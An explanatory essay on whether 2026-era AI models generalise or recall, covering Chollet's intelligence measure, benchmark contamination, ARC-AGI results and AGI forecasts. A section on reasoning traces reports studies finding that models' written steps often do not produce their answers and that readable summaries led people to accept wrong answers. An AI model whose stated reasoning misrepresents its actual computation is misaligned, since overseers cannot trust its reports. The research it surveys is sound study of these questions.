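| The length | Reverse THELAMPISONTHECHAIR | RIAHCEHTNOSIPMALEHT |
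| The kind of task | LAMP becomes ALMP and CHAIR becomes ACHIR. What does STONE become? | ENOST |

In the last test, the system has no instruction to follow. It has to work out the rule, alphabetical order, from two examples.

A system that had only memorised a list of words and their reversals would fail the first test if LAMP was not on the list. But a system could pass that test without having learned what reversing is. It might have a separate rule for each length of word, such as "write the fourth letter, then the third, the second and the first". That rule works for every four-letter word, so testing thousands of new ones would not reveal the problem, but testing one nineteen-letter string would if the system had no rule for that length.

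Neural networks can fail in this way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, all of which an ordinary search algorithm could solve. After training on 500,000 mazes without loops, one network solved 80% of new mazes from the same generator and 54% of mazes from a generator that makes longer corridors. It solved none of the cave-like mazes, which have open chambers and loops. Another network trained on mazes whose worked solutions took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range, 35% of those that took 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16% of those that took 4,000 to 4,500.

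### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills gives more credit for the harder kinds of generalisation. If we leave out some details about how a system's training might vary, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ V × S × D / (P + E) ]

V is the value placed on a task and S is the skill the system reaches. The other three quantities are shares of the information needed to solve the task. Chollet measures this information by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P (priors) is the share the system had at the start, and E (experience) is the share its training supplied. D (generalisation difficulty) is the share missing from the best solution to the training examples.

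Suppose two learners both get full marks on a test. The first starts with 10% of what the task requires, gets 50% from its lessons, and has to work out the remaining 40%. If V and S are both 1, the task contributes 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The second also starts with 10%, but its lessons supply the other 90%, and their examples cover all but 1% of what the test requires. For this learner, the task contributes 0.01 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.01.

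A high score after vast training is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. More training raises E, and it lowers D because more of the test questions resemble the training examples. Chollet intends this result, but his definition differs from what most people mean when they call, say, an experienced doctor intelligent.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real language model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task and developers rarely disclose all their training data. Researchers instead use puzzles that they expect to be unfamiliar to the models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at ARC Prize's puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. Cost is not the same as experience, but the finding illustrates that accuracy alone can miss large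 differences between systems.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it. Aguilera Briones worries that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

### Whether general intelligence needs it

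The argument for calling generalisable reasoning a prerequisite for AGI is that a general system will meet problems its developers did not anticipate, and recall covers only what the system has already met. ARC Prize adds that a system must be able to acquire skills and reason generally if it is to accelerate innovation.

Some generalisation is necessary, because there are about 8 × 10²⁶ possible strings of nineteen letters and no system could store the reversal of each one. The dispute is over whether a general system must also handle *kinds* of task it has never seen.

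If training covered almost every kind of task that people do, a system that generalised only modestly might pass LEAP's 90% threshold, though it would still fail ARC Prize's definition. But counting tasks can understate the importance of rare ones. A hospital manager may face an entirely new kind of problem only once in a decade, but if that problem is a pandemic, it matters more than a year of routine staff scheduling.

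Wide coverage does not explain everything models have done. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). The problem concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody had found a solution before, so the model could not have recalled one. It may have combined known techniques in a new way, as in the second test in the table but at a far higher level, though human mathematicians often do the same.

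Another objection is that people fail such tests too. Many people who can reverse LAMP would make a mistake reversing nineteen letters in their heads, though few would with a pencil. Failure on a long problem can therefore come from limited working memory, even when the person knows the rule. A fair comparison would let the machine take notes and give people the same reworded or longer questions.

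Human failures are more predictable, however. In the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a person's skill at one kind of problem often predicts their skill at similar ones, whereas AI systems can solve advanced mathematics and fail at an elementary problem. They may also answer a question in one wording but not in another that a person would consider equivalent. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Uneven ability makes success on one test a poor predictor of success on the next, though it does not rule out generalisation.

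Recall and reasoning may also lie on a continuum. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained models on reworded benchmark questions. The models improved on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. This is more than recall, because the models had not been trained on those other questions, but less than a general skill.

If recall and generalisable reasoning lie on a continuum, we learn more by measuring how far a skill extends beyond practised cases than by asking whether a system "really" reasons. Generalisable reasoning can still be a prerequisite for AGI, but the definition of AGI then has to include a threshold for it.

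### Contaminated and faulty tests

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or something close to them. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

Test problems still appear in the training data of newer models. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, using problems from repositories that many AI developers train on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the human programmer's fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models were also more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data.

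Faulty tests can make scores too low. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Prior exposure to some answers could therefore raise a model's score while faulty tests lower it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks in eight months. The company then examined that benchmark too. Better models, more exposure to the tasks, or both could explain the rise, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

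Researchers use three main safeguards, each with gaps:

- **Contamination checks** search the training data for copies of the test. Deleting exact copies is not enough, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models may remain.
- **Private test sets** keep the questions out of public view. But developers can still train on similar questions, and a private set may not be private from everyone. OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and had access to some of the solutions.
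- **Altered questions** change the names, numbers or wording, or add irrelevant facts. One altered problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44, then 58, then twice 44, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, and a solver that subtracts the five small kiwis has probably matched the phrase to a familiar type of sum.

None of these safeguards ensures that a test contains new kinds of task. Even a private exam tests only the first degree of generalisation if its question types are familiar.

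### What an honest score can miss

Even an uncontaminated score may not predict performance elsewhere. Coaching raises people's IQ scores but makes those scores worse at predicting performance on other tasks. Developers can adapt a model to a benchmark much more thoroughly than coaches can prepare a person, by changing both the model's design and its training data. Few benchmarks come with evidence that high scorers also do better at practical work. Exams written for people, such as the bar exam for lawyers, are also designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet.

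A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly by checking for a ruler, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. Language models can use subtler shortcuts. BERT, an early language model, solved almost all of the logic puzzles in one set, but its accuracy on the harder ones fell close to chance when researchers generated the puzzles by a slightly different method. The original method could also have produced the same kinds of puzzles.

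These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they do not show that current models lack general reasoning. BERT and the skin classifier date from 2018 and were far less capable than the models of 2026. Solutions to open problems are better evidence than benchmark scores because the training data cannot contain an answer that nobody has found. But success in mathematics may not carry over to running a school, because a proof is either correct or not, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train on.

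### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. If these steps produce the answer, reading them should help us see whether the model solved the problem or recalled the answer.

But correct steps followed by a correct answer show only an association between the two. The model's internal computation might produce both, just as severity influenced both treatment and recovery in the hospital's records. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore distinguishes steps that are consistent with the answer from steps that the answer depends on. Suppose a model has to calculate (3 + 4) × 5 and writes "7 × 5". If someone changes this to "8 × 5", a model that relies on the written step will answer 40, while one that relies on the original question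 will still answer 35.

Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University, who ran the maze experiments, are leading critics of treating the steps as reasoning. Their networks learned from both the finished paths and records of every move made by A*, a standard search algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other networks after pairing each maze with the search record of a different maze.

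| What the network learned from | Success on new mazes of the same kind | With longer corridors | Cave-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Paths and correct records | 80% | 54% | 0% |
| Paths and swapped records | 83% | 53% | 12% |

The irrelevant records helped about as much as the correct ones, and more on the cave-like mazes. Reinforcement learning did not make the records more reliable either. It raised the success rate of a network trained on cave-like mazes with correct records from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

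The swapped records show that a network can benefit from writing steps unrelated to the problem, but a network trained on correct steps may still use the steps it writes. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on correct records wrote a valid record for 98% of the correct paths it found in the top left-hand test.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that a model's steps may sometimes be meaningful, but say that they need not be. They suggest that training teaches a model to add text A to a task T such that

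P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

This condition does not require A to make sense to a reader. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In another experiment, 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the extra text a model generates helps it retrieve an answer, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. This could explain why models do best in mathematics and programming, where training can include many examples with checkable answers. But if retrieval is approximate enough to produce a new proof, it may be hard to distinguish from reasoning.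 The hypothesis is most useful when it predicts failure, for example on problems that need more steps than the model's training prepared it for.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes some of the evidence for such failures. An Apple study found that models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles, which he attributes to a training quirk that he says is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. He thinks the model that solved the unit distance problem reasoned as a person would.

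Experiments published in September 2026 suggest that the role of the written steps varies with the task and the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that the open model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly and put an error into one of its written steps. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The final answer became wrong in 4% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on harder reasoning problems. When they changed only numbers, the rate was still 4% on school mathematics but 65% on harder arithmetic, so the type of error was not the main cause of the differences between tasks. Perhaps a model can do an easy sum internally, whatever it has written, but needs its written steps for a hard one.

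When the error did not change the answer, the model had either ignored the error or noticed and corrected it. The automatic grader could not reliably tell which. It judged that the model had silently ignored the error in 4% to 89% of these cases, depending on the grader's instructions. Human graders agreed most with the version that gave 89%.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) intervened inside the network instead. The model had to follow and write down two to six links between invented words, such as "the teacher of Morp is Zindle", so it could not have recalled the answers. At one written step, they replaced the network's internal activity with activity from a run in which that step named a different word. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the one implied by the replacement 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they replaced activity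 at a random position. Editing the written word changed the answer 88% of the time, so tests that only edit text may overstate how much a model relies on its steps.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six. A difference in scoring may explain why this seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that steps matter *more* on harder problems. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only the answer that the altered step implied. If an alteration led a weak model to some other wrong answer, only Jia and Mu would count it.

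Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the most capable models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readable summaries can also mislead. In a study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who saw a model's steps or a summary of them became more likely to accept its wrong answers.

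A system with a misleading trace may still generalise, since it might solve new problems by internal computation that its text does not reflect. Mitchell compares such systems to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures through statistical associations that nobody fully understands. Researchers may not need to know how a system reached its answers if they can check each one. Otherwise the method matters, because a classifier that relies on rulers will fail at clinics that do not use them.

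## How current AI systems do on unfamiliar problems

Two papers from Apple researchers became the best-known evidence that language models fail on problems that differ from those in their training data. One tested models on altered school mathematics questions, and the other tested them on puzzles. Those models are now several generations old. Other researchers have since found faults in both papers, but some of the results have held up.

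### Altered school mathematics

The school mathematics problems in GSM8K are so widely used that many models have probably been trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. The 5,000 new questions need the same steps as the originals, so a model that has learned the steps should do equally well on both.

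Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Accuracy also fell with each condition added to a question. In one question, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a third rate of 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes brings the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18.

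Irrelevant facts lowered accuracy the most, by up to 65%. On the question about Oliver's kiwis, OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190. Most models did no better when given eight correct solutions to other versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy the steps of similar problems in their training data and cannot reason logically.

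Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed the results of changing names and numbers in the problems. The 5,000 questions come from only 100 problems, and a model that struggles with one problem will probably fail many of its 50 versions. Treating these failures as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. After allowing for this, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in performance in only 8 of 20 open models. The new questions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained the change in four of those eight.

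For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the worked examples, for instance by having the model write a short program. This suggests that many of the original errors came from arithmetic or the wording of the prompt. However, the reanalysis did not cover OpenAI's models or the tests with irrelevant facts, which were the strongest evidence in the original paper.

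### The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. By adding disks, researchers can make the puzzle much longer without changing its rules and test whether an AI system generalises to longer problems.

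In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they also began to reason less, though they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

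The AI researcher Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that the models were reaching the limit on answer length, or choosing to stop before then. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The table uses that estimate and also shows how often a solver with 99.5% accuracy on each move would finish without a mistake.

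| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list the moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

The token limit would make the 15-disk puzzle impossible to solve, but it cannot explain failures with 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first mistake with 8 disks typically came around move 40, well before the answer became unusually long. They removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a later version of the paper.

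The last column suggests a better explanation for much of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move is enough to make accuracy fall steeply. This would also explain why knowing the method did not help, since the models still had to carry it out. It does not explain why Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

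Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The test was small and preliminary, and the models may have recalled the answer, because such programs are common in textbooks. Still, the result shows that an agent able to run code could have solved the puzzle.

His most damaging objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original paper had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

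Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that long answers could not cause the failures, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. In the river-crossing test, success depended on more than the size of the puzzle. The model reliably took 100 pairs across when the boat held four people, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

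Newer models have improved, but in 2026 researchers were still finding that accuracy fell steeply as problems became more complex. GPT-5 scored 72% on the hardest group of tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), while most open models failed the Tower of Hanoi with six or more disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size, and doing better at one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

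Abrupt collapse is weak evidence that a model is matching patterns. Utsho and colleagues take it as a sign of this because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But their own formula multiplies the chance of success at every step, so even a solver that understands the puzzle will collapse suddenly if it makes occasional slips.

The declines are not universal. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. According to summaries of its reasoning, the model works out which blocks are on top of each one it needs, then deals with them in order. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the 2025 models had cut their reasoning short. None of these studies tested the models of late 2026.

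### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In ARC-AGI, the solver has to discover the rules, whereas a person can learn those of the Tower of Hanoi from a paragraph. Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 along with his measure of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same rule to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest.

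ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, combines several rules in one task. For instance, a key in the corner might assign a colour to each number of holes, so the solver would have to count the holes in every shape and repaint it to match. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve a task from the first version and five minutes to solve one from the second.

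Progress on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5%, partly by using test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then showed that language models could make progress by reasoning at length. Models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, despite years of growth in their size and training data.

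Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. GPT-5 scored 9.9% in August 2025, according to the model tracker AI Stats, and GPT-5.5 scored 85% in April 2026, according to the directory There's AI For That. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

These scores probably overstate how well models handle new kinds of task. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt represented the grid's colours as numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct colours for ARC-AGI puzzles, which suggests it had seen many of them in training. Developers can also have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, then train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. A model trained on millions of such puzzles would already know the kinds of task in the private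 test, even if the specific puzzles were new. ARC Prize believes that leading models have had such preparation, whether or not their developers intended it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but receives no instructions or stated goal. In the public game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover these effects and work out that the aim is to reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. Later levels add new mechanics.

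The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Here "human actions" is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. A model that needs 20 actions where the median person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model that needs fewer actions than the median can score up to 115%.

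Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, totalling 15. Suppose a model matches the human median on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the median on the fourth, which scores 0.25, and fails the last. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on easy levels cannot make up for failing hard ones.

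A low score can therefore mean that a model failed levels or that it completed them inefficiently. A model that completed every level but took twice as many actions as humans would score only 25%.

ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, which means at least two people completed each one. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. A perfect score is therefore well above what a typical person would achieve.

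In March 2026, the leading models scored almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% and examines 160 recordings of their games. Three errors kept recurring:

- **Seeing an effect without finding the rule.** In cd82, Opus noticed that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined them to copy the picture.
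- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.
- **Winning without understanding.** Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept that belief on the next level, where it failed.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but did not turn them into a plan.

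### How much the harness matters

Part of the problem was the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

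OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize replied that its official tests avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reports.

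Scores were already rising with the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. A fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, an eightfold improvement in two months.

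The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that it could work out the games but was poor at deciding what to write down for later. It scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. The adapter runs were also faster, and the best one cost $19,000 instead of $26,000, probably because the model did not have to keep working out the same things.

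Which score is more informative depends on the comparison. The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because they remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness treats all models alike, and ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Keeping good notes is also useful in itself, and Astra showed the same weakness on ACED.

Preserving a model's reasoning is different from giving it strategies for playing, and Astra's adapter adds no such strategies. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game outside those three, but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize took this as evidence that hand-built strategies do not carry over reliably to new games.

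Astra's efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even models that learned to finish the games would need far more actions than people. In the adapter run that beat the human median on 96% of levels, Astra used 52% fewer actions per level on average. In a separate test where it had tools, Astra wrote its own software for a maze with moving guards. It started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

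This is good evidence that Astra learned how unfamiliar games worked, which requires finding out what its actions cause. Some preparation may still have helped, because the public games and the format had been available for months, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could train on large numbers of similar games. But the private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so practice would have helped less than it did with the grid puzzles.

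Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's results page lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Its entry for GPT-6 matches the adapter score, so the newer figures may also come from harnesses that preserve reasoning.

ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI, and said when it launched the games that even a perfect score would not be proof. Every game is small and has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, whereas real work is messier. Even in ACED's simulated systems, where misleading correlations can hide a cause, Astra met the standard only 43% of the time.

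### Open problems in mathematics

A model cannot have seen the answer to an open problem in training. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem was an early example of AI solving such a problem, and the company also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that in any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed, we can choose a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use each edge twice.

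GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at the frontier of mathematics but scored 7.8% on a set of simple puzzle games. OpenAI took the contrast as a sign that the test was flawed, and the effect of the harness supports that view. But even with its reasoning preserved, the model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem rules out any similarly efficient method for the permanent.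 Both companies also produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

What we can learn about AI from such results depends on what people contributed. Models wrote the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and the unit distance problem took a single attempt. A proof made "with AI" would be much better evidence of general reasoning if it rested on the model's own ideas than if the model filled in the details of a mathematician's plan.

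### Where skills transfer less well

Mathematics suits AI systems because they have been trained on a great deal of it and its answers are often checkable. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate any field where both conditions hold, but remain limited elsewhere. It claims that human reasoning, by contrast, does not depend on knowledge of the field. That is an exaggeration, since a good lawyer can't diagnose a faulty jet engine without learning about engines. It is more useful to compare how quickly people and models can learn enough about a field to reason well in it.

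Scores on the three versions of ARC-AGI show how narrow a reasoning skill can be. ARC Prize's results page includes these models from September and October 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

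DeepSeek's model scored close to Sonnet on the grid puzzles but far below it on the games. Its ability to infer a rule from examples on a page did not carry over to finding rules by acting. Differences between harnesses may account for some of the gap, and the squared scoring formula exaggerates it. Still, anyone predicting results on the third test from the first two would have badly overestimated most of the models.

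**Tasks without checkable answers.** Systems score lower on work with no single right answer than on ARC-AGI-3, where scores are near-perfect and the game always shows whether the player has completed a level. In 2026, the best of six models got 64.6 out of 100 on open what-if questions. The best system in the Continual Learning Exam completed 48% of its professional assignments. These tasks were also long or broad, so the lack of a checkable answer may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

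**Computer use.** OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, operating a computer through Codex, won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That shows some transfer to new software, but one win does not establish how reliable the model is. ARC Prize expects agents to have the same difficulties with unfamiliar websites and office tools that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had with its games. For example, an agent might learn what a button does but not how it fits into the procedure for approving an invoice. Mistakes in an office system may also take days to become apparent.

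**Physical control.** ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test physical control, because its games wait for the player. A model can reason for several minutes before pressing a key, but a robot that has knocked over a glass has a fraction of a second to catch it. The designers deliberately left out quick reactions so that the games would test reasoning. Mathematical proofs don't test quick reactions either.

**Learning from few examples.** The best models are now very good at solving puzzles from few examples. They infer a rule from a handful of grids, and Astra learned new games from fewer actions than most people needed. The remaining gap is partly cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The puzzles also provide all the information needed to solve them, whereas a new manager who has seen two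 projects fail must work out which of the many differences between them mattered.

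## What surveys and forecasters say about the date of AGI

Forecasts published in 2026 for the arrival of AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. This range partly reflects real disagreement about how fast AI is improving and partly how survey questions are phrased.

### LEAP's median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its LEAP survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year they would expect this to happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

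The 2050 date assumes that at some point this century the panel will agree that AGI exists. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the overall chance at 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough, because the people who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other.

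The question is also about when the panel will *agree* that a system is AGI, which could be later than the arrival of AGI. Panellists might want to see how the system performs in law, accountancy and hundreds of other professions before they agree.

The median forecast can be 2050 even if experts haven't settled on a date around then. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all the questions in LEAP's early waves came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

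The eighth wave also included a question about what would enable AGI or block it by 2040, but the institute's summary gives the dates and leaves out the answers to this question. The dates alone do not show whether experts were worried about causal reasoning, continual learning or generalisation. An expert might equally choose 2050 because of the cost limit in the definition, or because they expect governments to slow AI down.

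### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. On a separate question, about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

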